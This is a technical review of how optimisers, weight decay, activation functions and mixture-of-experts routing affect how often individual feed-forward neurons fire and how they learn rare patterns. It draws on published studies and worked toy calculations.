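Isolated events can offset the decay. If each event adds 5.8η to a weight and events come N steps apart, decay removes about N·η·λ·θ between them. With λ = 0.1, the two balance at θ = 58/N, whatever the learning rate. Keeping a weight at 0.02 therefore takes one event every 2,900 steps, or about one every 2.9 billion tokens with batches of a million tokens. This assumes that every event pushes the weight in the same direction and that ε is negligible. If the pushes partly cancel, the neuron has to fire more often to maintain the weight.

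Shrinking a neuron's weights can't reopen its ReLU gate on a fixed input, because multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the sign of w·x. The exception is a neuron with a positive bias that doesn't decay. Any other neuron's gate can reopen only if its inputs change.

Under SiLU, shrinking the gate weights moves a negative g towards zero, where the slope is 0.5. Once g rises above −1.28, the gradient can open the gate if a larger SiLU(g) would lower the loss.

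But the steeper slope doesn't guarantee a larger gradient. Weight decay also shrinks the up weights and the output vector, and the gate weights' gradient is proportional to both. Suppose all three sets of weights shrink to a tenth of their size. The gate moves from −6 to −0.6, and the slope goes from −0.012 to 0.22. But the product of the other two factors falls to a hundredth of its original value, so the gradient shrinks to less than a fifth of its original size. Adam's rescaling can compensate if ε is small enough, and the gradient now has the sign needed to open the gate.

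Experiments suggest that strong weight decay does affect rare patterns and idle units. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) found that stronger weight decay substantially increased the loss on rare tokens and left common ones almost unaffected. The average training loss largely hid this increase because common tokens dominate it. This evidence is about the tokens a model predicts, so it doesn't show which neurons changed.

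Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that stronger regularisation led to more dead units in image networks trained with Adam. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), small networks had more squared-ReLU units than the task needed, and weight decay pruned the spare ones. A dead unit in such a network may therefore have been unnecessary from the start.

### Rare classes under gradient descent and Adam

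Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, 2024) tested whether this rescaling helps with rare data. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens to be predicted into ten groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the data. Adam made progress on all ten groups, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain method applied to batches, made little or no progress on the rarest ones.

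They then created the same imbalance in an image task. Half of the examples were handwritten digits, in ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and the rest were spread across about 10,000 new classes with five images each. Gradient descent learned the common half and almost nothing of the rare half, while Adam learned both. This happened even when every step used the whole dataset, so the difference can't be explained by rare classes being absent from some steps.

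Kunstner and colleagues argue that a class's frequency multiplies its gradient, and that Adam removes this factor. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient, removes it completely and performed about as well as Adam. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent. They don't claim that class imbalance is the only reason Adam does better than gradient descent.

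These results support the calculation for p, but they concern output classes. A hidden neuron's activation frequency can change as it learns, whereas a word's frequency in the training text is fixed.

### Dead neurons under different optimisers

Adam left more dead neurons than SGD in a controlled experiment, which is surprising if Adam gives rarely firing neurons larger updates. Ren and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, trained small ReLU transformers on sequences of five characters from a five-letter alphabet. Only 3,125 such sequences exist, so they could check every neuron on all 15,625 token positions. A neuron that never fired in this check was dead for every possible input.

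In the researchers' largest model, trained with Adam, nearly 10% of the neurons were dead by the end of training. The number of dead neurons rose in sudden jumps that coincided with spikes in the loss. The researchers then compared optimisers.

| Optimiser | β₁ | β₂ | Result | Largest step after a long silence (learning rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.9 | none | no loss spikes, no rise in dead neurons | no fixed limit |
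| Adam | 0.9 | 0.999 | loss spikes, jumps in dead neurons | 3.2 |
| RMSProp | none | 0.99 | unstable training, more dead neurons | 10 |
| Adam with little momentum | 0.01 | 0.999 | worse loss spikes, number of dead neurons fluctuates more | 31 |

AdamW behaved much like Adam. The last column is based on a bound from Kingma and Ba, not on Ren and Liu's results. The bound, (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), applies when the gradient has been zero at every earlier step. SGD has no such limit because its step is proportional to the gradient, so a weak event moves the weights only slightly.

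The two optimisers with the largest possible steps were also the least stable. This suggests that the rescaling that helps a rarely firing neuron learn can also move its weights so far that its gate closes on every input. Ren and Liu's results don't establish this, because SGD may have moved all the weights less, and loss spikes also occurred in models without feed-forward layers. With the now common β₂ of 0.95, the first step after a silence is 0.447 times the learning rate, so the effect may be weaker in large language models.

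### Muon and rare associations

Muon is a newer optimiser that rescales a whole weight matrix at once. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 as examples of large models trained with it.

Any gradient matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength called a singular value. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. Muon keeps the patterns but gives them all the same strength. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, derived that this should reduce the loss more than a plain gradient step when the gradient is spread over many patterns while the layer's inputs concentrate in a few directions. They found that the inputs to the output-vector matrices were concentrated in this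 way throughout the training of a small GPT-style model.

Equal strengths should help with rare facts, since a rare fact contributes a weak pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a model with 160 million weights to answer questions about invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All the optimisers did well on the people who appeared most often. Muon did best on the rarest people, Adam came second and SGD with momentum did poorly.

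Wang and colleagues also trained models of the same size on web text, applying Muon to some matrices and Adam to the rest. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps for models with gated feed-forward layers.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.884 |
| Attention query and key | 3.852 |
| Attention value and output | 3.687 |
| Attention value and output, plus feed-forward | 3.531 |
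| All attention and feed-forward | 3.513 |

Most of the gain came from the feed-forward matrices and the attention matrices that write to the residual stream. In the biography task, too, Muon helped with rare people mainly through these matrices.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that gradient descent learns each fact at a rate set by the fact's frequency, while Muon learns them all at nearly the same rate. The proof assumes that the vectors representing different facts are at right angles. The paper also shows that sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, can match Muon only if each fact lines up with its own coordinates, which is unlikely in practice.

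### Muon and neglected neurons

Muon can treat facts evenly and still update neurons unevenly. Suppose two neurons receive gradients along the same input direction, one a hundred times smaller than the other. The gradients form a single pattern, and Muon preserves the ratio within it, so the neuron with the smaller gradient gets an update a hundred times smaller. If the gradients lie along input directions at right angles, they form two patterns, and both neurons get updates of the same size. Adam would give the neurons updates of about the same size in either case.

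A feed-forward layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so most neurons have to share directions. Dewulf and colleagues proved that in such a layer, a neuron with a small enough gradient also gets a small update from Muon, provided the weakest pattern in the matrix isn't too weak. They propose that small updates keep the neuron's contribution small, so it continues to receive small gradients.

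They trained SwiGLU models with 340 million and 1.1 billion weights, using batches of four million tokens. Under Muon the neurons split into two groups, one with normal-sized updates and one with near-zero updates. They then changed Muon so that each neuron's gate and up weights received updates of equal size. The group with near-zero updates disappeared, and the smaller model's loss on held-out text fell from 2.591 to 2.561. Models with squared ReLU showed the same split under Muon, and neurons that collapsed early never recovered.

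The experiment changed the updates themselves, so it is direct evidence that their size affects whether neurons take part in the computation. It doesn't show what the recovered neurons learned.

Dewulf and colleagues also looked for neglected neurons in two released models trained with Muon. They froze the weights, accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps and counted neurons with both very low activity and very small potential updates, a looser standard than never firing at all. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion weights, 5,633 of 524,288 neurons met this standard, mostly in the first ten layers. In the mixture-of-experts model Laguna-XS.2, 2,341 of the 8,192 neurons (29%) in the first layer, an ordinary feed-forward layer, met it. The later layers consist of small experts with fewer neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so Muon gives every neuron an update of the same size, and Dewulf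 and colleagues found no neglected neurons there.

Almost all of the neglected neurons were the same ones on web text, code and mathematics, so they probably weren't specialized for one of these subjects. Neurons that respond to something rarer than these datasets contain could also be neglected on all three.

The comparison has no AdamW baseline, so it doesn't show that Muon neglects more neurons than AdamW. AdamW did worse on a different measure in *NerVE* (2026), which compared how many dimensions the activity in feed-forward layers effectively spreads over. With AdamW, the values entering the activation function in early layers collapsed into a few dominant directions. With Muon, they stayed more spread out in almost every layer, and the model reached a lower perplexity.

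## Two neurons learning a common and a rare pattern

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how frequency can shape what a neuron learns. Input pattern A occurs on 90% of tokens and pattern B on the other 10%. The two patterns are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are their target outputs. The neurons are ReLUs without biases, trained by plain gradient descent with very small steps. The loss is half the squared distance between output and target.

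### One neuron per pattern

Suppose a neuron fires only on a pattern with frequency p, so that p is also its activation frequency. Let a be its activation on the pattern and b the length of its output vector, which points at the target. The neuron then produces a fraction q = ab of the required output. Gradient descent changes a at the rate p·b·(1 − q) and b at the rate p·a·(1 − q). If a and b start equal they stay equal, and

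dq/dt = 2pq(1 − q)

One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.5 takes ln(99)/(2p) units, or about 2.3/p. This takes the common neuron 2.6 units and the rare one 23. When the common neuron is half trained, the rare one's q has only risen from 0.010 to 0.017.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived an equation of this form for networks without activation functions, with the strength of the correlation between an input pattern and its output in place of p. The solution is an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise.

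Both neurons need the same exposure to their own pattern, since p times the learning time is 2.3 in each case. The rare neuron learns just as much per occurrence, but takes longer because its pattern occurs less often. Adam reduces the difference in learning time because it largely cancels the factor p.

Frequency here means how often the same input direction recurs. Kunstner and colleagues point out that gradient descent can fit rare classes as fast as common ones when the examples are all at right angles to one another, because it then learns each example separately.

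### A neuron that fires on both patterns

Now suppose a neuron's gate is open on both A and B. Its activation on each pattern starts at 0.1, as does the component of its output vector along each target. While these numbers are small, A contributes nine times as much to the neuron's gradient as B does.

| Gate open on | Updates per 100 tokens | Updates from B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 90 | 0 | half-learns A by 2.6 units |
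| B only | 10 | 10 | half-learns B by 23 units |
| A and B | 100 | 10 | learns A, loses its response to B |

The shared neuron's activation on B rises from 0.10 to about 0.12 after 3 units of time, then halves about every 8 units. By the time it starts to fall, the neuron's output vector points at A's target, so firing on B adds the wrong output. The gradient from B's tokens therefore lowers the neuron's response to B.

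Even a large head start for B may not keep the neuron representing B. Suppose the neuron has learned B perfectly, its output vector has no component along A's target, and it fires faintly on A. If no other neuron produces A's output, the gradient from A retrains the neuron to produce it instead of B's. Saxe and colleagues describe the general rule that a linear network with fewer hidden units than patterns has only one stable end state, in which it represents the strongest patterns. The rule applies here because a ReLU neuron that fires on both patterns is linear across them.

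The neuron that fires only on B avoids this because its gate is closed on A. It gets only ten updates, but all of them come from B. The shared neuron gets the same ten, plus ninety that turn it towards A.

A closed gate protects a SwiGLU neuron less. With g = 2 on B and g = −2 on A, and all other factors equal, the 90 gradients that leak into the gate weights on A have about three-quarters the total size of the 10 open-gate gradients on B. Because the leaked gradients all come from one pattern, they are unlikely to cancel each other out.

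### The feedback loop and the random start

A ReLU neuron receives gradient only from inputs that make it fire. That gradient can strengthen its response to those inputs. A stronger response gives the output vector a larger gradient, and a longer output vector gives the input weights a larger gradient. This is why q appears as a factor in its own growth rate.

Random initial weights determine where the loop starts. In the two-pattern model, about a quarter of neurons start out firing only on A, a quarter only on B, a quarter on both and a quarter on neither. Those that fire on neither never learn, because the inputs are fixed.

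A neuron that fires on one pattern can also fail to learn it. If its output vector initially points away from the target, the gradient lowers the neuron's activation while turning the vector toward the target. The neuron stops firing before the vector has turned if the vector's negative component along the target is larger in magnitude than the activation. When the input and output weights are random and have the same typical size, this happens to one in four neurons that fire on one pattern.

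*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves a version of the loop, assuming inputs at right angles to each other, a single output number, and very small starting weights balanced between input and output. As in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks*, only the inputs a neuron already fires on change its direction early in training, so neurons that fire on the same inputs end up pointing along the same line.

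The loop can also make the same neurons fit many inputs. In the theorem, neurons that fire on every example with a positive target grow together and fit all of those examples. Another group then fits the examples with negative targets, and the remaining neurons stay idle. The trained network is equivalent to one with two neurons.

Newer results also tie a neuron's final role to its starting weights. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that randomly initialised ReLU neurons specialise early in training when their starting weights are small enough. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), ReLU neurons that start with a single periodic pattern mostly keep it, and gradient steps reinforce it.

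But a random start can also produce polysemantic neurons. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which one neuron comes to represent several features by chance, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then preserve the arrangement.

### The neural race

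The shared neuron in the two-pattern model fails because A and B need unrelated outputs. If they needed the same output, sharing would help. With the same starting values of 0.1, a shared neuron would half-learn B after about 7 units instead of 23, because training on A's tokens would build an output vector that also works for B.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies this effect in gated deep linear networks. Instead of activation functions, these networks have gates that switch groups of units on or off for each input. The researchers set the gates in advance. A pathway is a route from input to output through open gates.

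In the paper's main example, a network has to connect many input sources to many output channels, using the same mapping each time. Each pathway learns from the dataset's statistics multiplied by the probability that the pathway is active, which is the factor p again. But weights that several pathways share receive gradient from all of them, so they learn faster. The pathways all reduce the same error, and the most widely shared one reduces it fastest. This bias towards sharing requires small initial weights.

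Because the gates are fixed, the theory can't explain how a neuron comes to fire on one input and not another. Still, on exclusive or, a logic task with four examples, a version of the theory with four pathways, each active on one example, closely reproduced the loss curve of a ReLU network with 128 neurons.

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for the gates that reproduce a ReLU network's learning on a harder task. The input names an object and one of three contexts, and the network has to list the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one, but the network had no neurons specific to one context. One group of neurons fired in all three contexts, and three other groups each fired in two.

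Jarvis and colleagues proved that this arrangement learns faster on this task than any other in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent group fired in all but one context. The theory assumes that the network's weights quickly line up with the main patterns in the data, and every context was equally common. Even so, the result is evidence against expecting a separate neuron for every rare situation, because a neuron that fires in several situations learns faster when they have enough in common.

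### Unequal starting weights

In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) study when one of two neurons learns a whole task by itself. They call a neuron specialised if it handles a feature alone while the others stay inactive. This differs from firing on a narrow set of inputs. Their solvable model has two linear neurons, random Gaussian inputs and a single output.

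In the notation used above, each neuron's b² − a² stays constant throughout training, and a larger value makes the neuron learn faster. If the faster neuron finishes learning before the slower one has learned much, little error remains for the slower one to learn from.

In the two-pattern model, a neuron with b² − a² = 1 goes from q = 0.01 to 0.5 in about 0.59/p units, while a balanced neuron takes 2.3/p. A rare neuron with this advantage needs 5.9 units, compared with 2.6 for a balanced common neuron. A lucky initialization can therefore make up for much of a low frequency, but if both neurons have the same imbalance, the common one is still nine times faster.

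Jarvis and colleagues also simulated small nonlinear networks and found that unequal initial output weights had the strongest influence on specialisation, with both ReLU and a sigmoidal activation function. They acknowledge that their inputs and tasks are far simpler than real data.

### Learning times for whole skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the 1/p rule to skills. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units called quanta, each either learned or not, and that how often each is needed to predict text follows a power law. If learning a skill takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p, the average loss also falls as a power law, even though each skill appears suddenly.

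They tested this by training one-layer ReLU networks with Adam on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. A subtask's learning time scaled with its frequency p as p^(−0.81), instead of the p^(−1) they had expected. At that rate, a ninefold difference in frequency means about a sixfold difference in learning time.

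An exponent this close to −1 is surprising, given what Adam does to the factor p. Noise may partly explain this. The frequencies in their experiment imply that the rarest subtask appeared about once per batch of 20,000 examples, so its gradients were probably noisy.

The basic model assumes that predicting each token depends on at most one skill. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes in the Pythia language models, which suggests that several skills contribute.

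Later work disputes how the learning proceeds. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, as the two neurons above do. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) uses one fitted parameter to reproduce the S-shaped learning curves of a two-layer network on the same kind of task. All of these papers study skills, each of which could be spread over many neurons.

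### Neurons that start out silent

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) changed how often neurons fire at the start of training. Their networks had 1,024 ReLU neurons and had to recover 512 independent features from an input of 64 numbers. In the main experiments, each feature was present in one sample in 64.

The neurons' biases started near −1, so at first no neuron fired and no gradient flowed. Weight decay, applied only to the biases, then slowly pulled them towards zero until the neurons began to fire. With this start, most features got their own neuron across a range of learning rates. When the biases started near zero instead, low learning rates left many neurons polysemantic, although the loss was about the same.

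The two-pattern model suggests why a negative bias might help. Without one, each pattern has a 50% chance of making a neuron fire, so one neuron fires on both patterns for every two that fire on only one. If a bias cuts that chance to 10%, the ratio becomes one to 18. A larger share of the neurons that fire then start with updates from only one pattern.

When some features were much rarer than others, the number of single-feature neurons kept rising after the loss levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect the networks were still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the loss. When all the features were very rare, the biases decayed before the networks had learned most of them, and fewer neurons specialised. In the run with the highest learning rate, some neurons kept large negative biases and seemed to go unused.

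This is the most direct evidence here that firing rarely at the start can make neurons narrow. But the task rewards recovering separate features, and the method works only when few features are present at once. When a typical sample contained 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no single-feature neurons remained.

### Predictions for real models

Loss curves alone aren't enough to test these ideas. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026) predicts the loss of small networks well on simple tasks using a model without distinguishable neurons, even though the real neurons clearly specialise. The predictions below are therefore about individual neurons.

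- What a neuron fires on early in training should predict what it fires on at the end. Training again from the same initial weights on reshuffled data should give many neurons the same role.
- Neurons for rare patterns should form later than neurons for common ones, though Adam should shorten the delay. Making a pattern more frequent in the training data should make its neuron form earlier.
- Neurons that start out firing rarely should become narrower than neurons that start out firing often.
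- Neurons should fire across many contexts when those contexts need similar outputs. Narrow neurons should be more common for patterns whose outputs have little in common with others.
- Letting more gradient through closed gates should help rarely firing neurons if they learn too little for lack of gradient. If they are narrow because closed gates keep other patterns out, the same change should make them broader.

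## How often neurons fire in Llama-2 and in mixture-of-experts models

At the start of training, random weights leave about half of a layer's gates open on any given token. Training closes most of them, and some neurons end up firing far more often than others. The size of this difference depends on the model and on the definition of firing.

### The lazy neuron phenomenon

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues tracked this decline in T5-Base, a ReLU language model with 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. By the end of training, an average of 2.7% of activations were above zero, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest.

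The average is this low because most neurons fire rarely, not because a few always fire and many are dead. Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a trained T5 model and counted how often each neuron in the first layer fired. Every neuron fired at least once. A few fired on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001%, or roughly four tokens. Other layers looked similar.

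Since 99% of the neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, over 90% of the layer fired on between 1% and 10%. Adam can largely even out a tenfold difference in frequency. Only about 30 neurons fired on less than 1% of tokens.

The sparsity doesn't seem to come only from rare patterns in the data. When Li and colleagues trained image transformers on random labels, every layer had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. Sparsity also appeared with random images, and with an endless supply of random images and labels. They suggest that training itself pushes activations down, and they proved for a simplified model that the first gradient steps do this. A neuron's low firing rate is therefore weak evidence that it detects a rare pattern.

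Larger models were sparser. In a T5 model with 32 layers, fewer than 1% of neurons were active in many of the middle layers. Wider layers had a smaller share of active neurons but more active neurons in total.

### Three measurements of Llama-2

Llama-2 uses SwiGLU, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active. *Mixture-of-Channels* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted open gates. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) ranked activations by magnitude. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured the length of the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream.

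| Study | Model and layers | Text | Counts as active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2, three layers | not specified | g above zero | about 30% of gates open |
| Pei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | WikiText-2 | among the layer's 1,000 largest activations for the token | most neurons active on about 7% of tokens, some on nearly all |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, all layers | mixed corpus | output longer than an adjustable threshold | most outputs small, a few large |

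The 30% figure is an average over neurons and tokens, so it doesn't show how much neurons differ. It is consistent with Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that 62% to 83% of gates were closed.

The rates from Pei and colleagues show a difference between neurons, but the average rate depends on the cut-off, which is the number of neurons per layer counted as active on each token. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, so a cut-off of 1,000 gives an average of 9.1%, and the cut-off of 10 that they used in their main experiments gives 0.09%.

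The average also gives a rough estimate of how many neurons are active on nearly every token. If most neurons were active on 7% of tokens and the rest on all of them, an average of 9.1% would mean that about 2% of neurons, or 250 per layer, are always active. The real rates are more spread out than this.

Pei and colleagues used the two groups to speed up the model. They kept the most frequently active neurons on for every token, sorted the rest into groups of neurons that tend to fire together, and let a router choose among those groups. With a quarter of the neurons switched off for each token and a little fine-tuning, the model scored 69.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, compared with 76.0% for the full model. An earlier method that ignored frequency scored 60.8%. This suggests that the frequently active neurons matter on most tokens, although the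 two methods also build the router differently.

Zhang and colleagues found that dropping the smallest 70% of neuron outputs for each token lowered benchmark performance by only about 1%, while dropping 95% lowered it by more than 5%. An output's length depends on u and the output vector as well as the gate, so the smallest 70% of outputs are not simply those of the 70% of neurons with closed gates.

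In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the newer models Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5. They set the smallest activations to zero and found the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. They could generally remove a larger share from larger models. This measures how many neurons a model needs for each token, not how often each neuron fires.

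### How far below zero closed gates are

How much gradient leaks through closed gates depends on how far below zero g is on closed tokens. Suppose g is 2 on open tokens and −2 on closed ones, with all other factors equal. A neuron open on 30% of tokens then gets about 16% of its gate weights' gradient mass from closed tokens, and one open on 1% gets about 89%. If g is −10 on closed tokens instead, these shares fall to about 0.1% and 4%.

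The histograms from Wu and colleagues show that most gates in the layers studied are negative, but their 70% figure doesn't separate gates near −1 from gates far below it. *RoShift* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a given neuron's SiLU(g) values typically centre on a nonzero number. Song, Seo and colleagues subtracted each neuron's median value, skipped the neurons whose remaining value was small, and corrected for the subtraction at the end of the layer.

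In Llama-3.1-8B with half of the computation skipped, subtracting the medians raised average accuracy on 11 benchmarks from 52.4% to 58.6%, compared with 63.9% for the full model. If nearly all closed gates were around −10, a typical median would be about −0.0005, and subtracting it would make almost no difference. Many gates must therefore often be close enough to zero to produce a non-negligible output.

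Different values of g can give nearly the same SiLU(g). SiLU is about −0.19 at both g = −0.5 and g = −2.5, but its slope is 0.26 at the first point and −0.10 at the second, so the gate weights' gradients have opposite signs and different sizes.

Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinearity-Aware LoRA*, recorded g itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They divided the gate values into three regions, with boundaries at −1.28 and 1.28, and compared checkpoints 250 steps apart. Over the whole run, gates changed region about 14 times for every 100 gate values, and about 13 of those changes were into or out of the region below −1.28. Almost no gate moved directly between the lowest and highest regions.

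If gates move by similar amounts on both sides of zero, far more of them must lie near −1.28, where SiLU's slope changes sign, than near 1.28. Many closed gates therefore seem to be in the range where the leak is strong or changes direction, although a large group that never crossed a boundary could also lie far below −1.28.

The activation function affects the distribution of the gates' pre-activations. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports very different distributions in Llama and Falcon, which uses GELU. To rule out differences in training data, the researchers trained OPT models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch, using four activation functions ranging from SiLU to ReLU. The distributions started out identical and gradually diverged. The closer the function was to ReLU, the more the pre-activations concentrated around zero. Firing frequencies measured in T5 therefore don't reliably predict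 those in Llama-2.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* also shows that similar models can use their gates differently. With SiLU replaced by a function that falls back to zero for large g, the share of gates above 0.88 rose from 2.7% to 5.2% in the smaller model and fell from 5.0% to 4.0% in the larger one. The loss changed by only about 0.1% in each case.

### Training without closed neurons

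Wu and colleagues also trained models in which closed neurons received no gradient. For each token, their method keeps the neurons with the largest g, about 19% of the layer, and sets the rest to zero. If about 30% of gates are open, as in Llama-2, this zeroes every closed neuron and some weakly open ones.

| Weights | Standard SwiGLU perplexity | Perplexity with only the largest g |
|---|---|---|
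| 60 million | 30.44 | 30.59 |
| 130 million | 23.92 | 24.02 |
| 350 million | 18.26 | 18.57 |
| 1 billion | 15.56 | 15.80 |

Removing the leak did little harm in these models. ReLU models, which also have no leak, did worse, with perplexities of 28.98 at 130 million weights and 19.07 at 350 million, so the missing leak can't fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that the new method keeps a fixed number of neurons active on every token, whereas ReLU allows any number to be inactive.

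### How routing changes a neuron's frequency

A mixture-of-experts layer divides its neurons into groups called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the picked experts' outputs, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its score.

A neuron can fire only when the router picks its expert. Its activation frequency is therefore

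p = (share of tokens sent to the expert) × (share of those tokens on which the gate is open)

The second share may be higher than it would be over all text, because the router can learn to send an expert the tokens that suit its neurons.

If the router doesn't pick an expert for a token, small changes to that expert's weights can't affect the token's output. All of the expert's neurons then get exactly zero gradient from that token, even with SwiGLU. If the router does pick the expert, the weight it assigns to the expert multiplies each neuron's gradient.

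OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts per layer and routes each token to eight of them, so each expert gets 12.5% of tokens if the load is even. This example assumes a neuron's gate is open on 30% of its expert's tokens, a figure borrowed from Llama-2. Each training batch contains about 4.2 million tokens, which divide as follows.

| State | Tokens per batch | Gradient to the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Expert picked, gate open | 157,500 | through the open gate |
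| Expert picked, gate closed | 367,500 | leak only |
| Expert not picked | 3,675,000 | none |

The neuron in the mixture model fires on 3.75% of tokens. In an ordinary SwiGLU neuron that fired equally often, gradient would leak through closed gates on the other 96.25%. With closed gates at −2 and open gates at 2, the leaked gradient would have about twice the mass of the gradient through open gates. In the mixture model it has only about a fifth of that mass, because most tokens never reach the neuron. The claim that gradient arrives mainly through open gates is therefore more accurate with routing.

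Routing can also make neurons differ much more in how often they fire. If the same expert received only 0.1% of tokens, it would process 4,200 per batch, and the neuron's gate would be open on 1,260 of them. That is 0.03% of all tokens in the batch, even though the gate is just as likely to be open when the expert runs.

In Schug (2026), *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, each expert is a single neuron, and a gating network chooses which ones to use. The largest models use less than 0.1% of their feed-forward weights on each token, so the average neuron is active on fewer than about one token in a thousand. The neurons have no activation function of their own, and adding ReLU, GELU or SiLU made perplexity worse. At equal training computation, replacing ordinary feed-forward layers with this design improved perplexity. A model can therefore learn well even when its average neuron is rarely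 active, though some individual neurons could still be undertrained.

### Load balancing

An expert that the router rarely picks gets little training. It stays less useful than the others, so the router is unlikely to pick it more often. Load balancing is meant to break this loop by spreading tokens more evenly across experts.

One common way to spread tokens evenly across experts is to add a penalty to the training loss when some experts receive too many. When Pei and colleagues fine-tune their restructured models, they balance the load by giving each expert a bias, a number added to its score before the router picks experts. After each step, they lower the bias by 0.001 if the expert received more than an even share of tokens and raise it by 0.001 if it received less. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

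For example, suppose an expert's score on some token is 0.01 and the lowest winning score is 0.05. If nothing else changes, the bias closes the gap in about 40 steps. The expert then starts processing such tokens, and its neurons receive gradient from them.

Balancing the load across experts doesn't equalise how often the neurons inside them fire. A neuron whose gate stays closed on every token its expert receives still gets at most the small gradient that leaks through a closed gate. Equal loads may also conflict with specialisation, because an expert suited to a subject that makes up 1% of the text can reach a 12.5% share of the load only by taking many tokens about other subjects.

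### OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how importance spreads over neurons as a mixture-of-experts model learns. They compared checkpoints of OLMoE-1B-7B with those of OLMo-7B, a dense model in which every token passes through every neuron. They used 906 prompts with known answers, on subjects such as capital cities, antonyms and the colours of fruit.

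Their importance score measures how much a neuron's output raises the log-probability of the correct answer:

score = log p(answer, with the neuron's output added) − log p(answer, without it)

If adding the neuron's output raises the answer's probability from 10% to 20%, the score is 0.69. A negative score means the neuron makes the answer less likely.

At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated each neuron's "positive update", which is how much the size of its score had grown since the previous checkpoint, counting any decrease as zero. The 1% of neurons that had grown most accounted for an average of 48.9% of the total growth in OLMoE and 26.4% in OLMo.

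These "updates" are changes in a score and don't measure weight changes or gradient size. A neuron's score can rise because earlier layers now send it a different input, even if its own weights haven't changed. A neuron can also receive large gradients from computer code or French text and have no effect on these prompts. Gradients that cancel over a batch can have magnitudes that add up to a large total without changing the score.

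Selecting the 1% of neurons with the largest increases in score also makes some concentration inevitable. If the changes in score were just noise from a normal distribution, these neurons would still account for about 7% of the total. Routing raises this baseline because neurons in unselected experts have a score of exactly zero. If only one neuron in eight could have a nonzero score, as on a single OLMoE prompt, the same noise would give the top 1% about 37% of the total. Different prompts use different experts, which should reduce this effect over the full set of prompts. Routing could still explain much of the gap between the two models, even if training changes individual neurons just as strongly in both.

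Wang and colleagues also compared the 1% of neurons with the largest scores at successive checkpoints. By the end of training, about 61% of this group stayed in it from one checkpoint to the next in OLMoE, but only about 9% did in OLMo. Two random groups of this size would share about 1% of their members, so noise doesn't explain why the same neurons stayed important.

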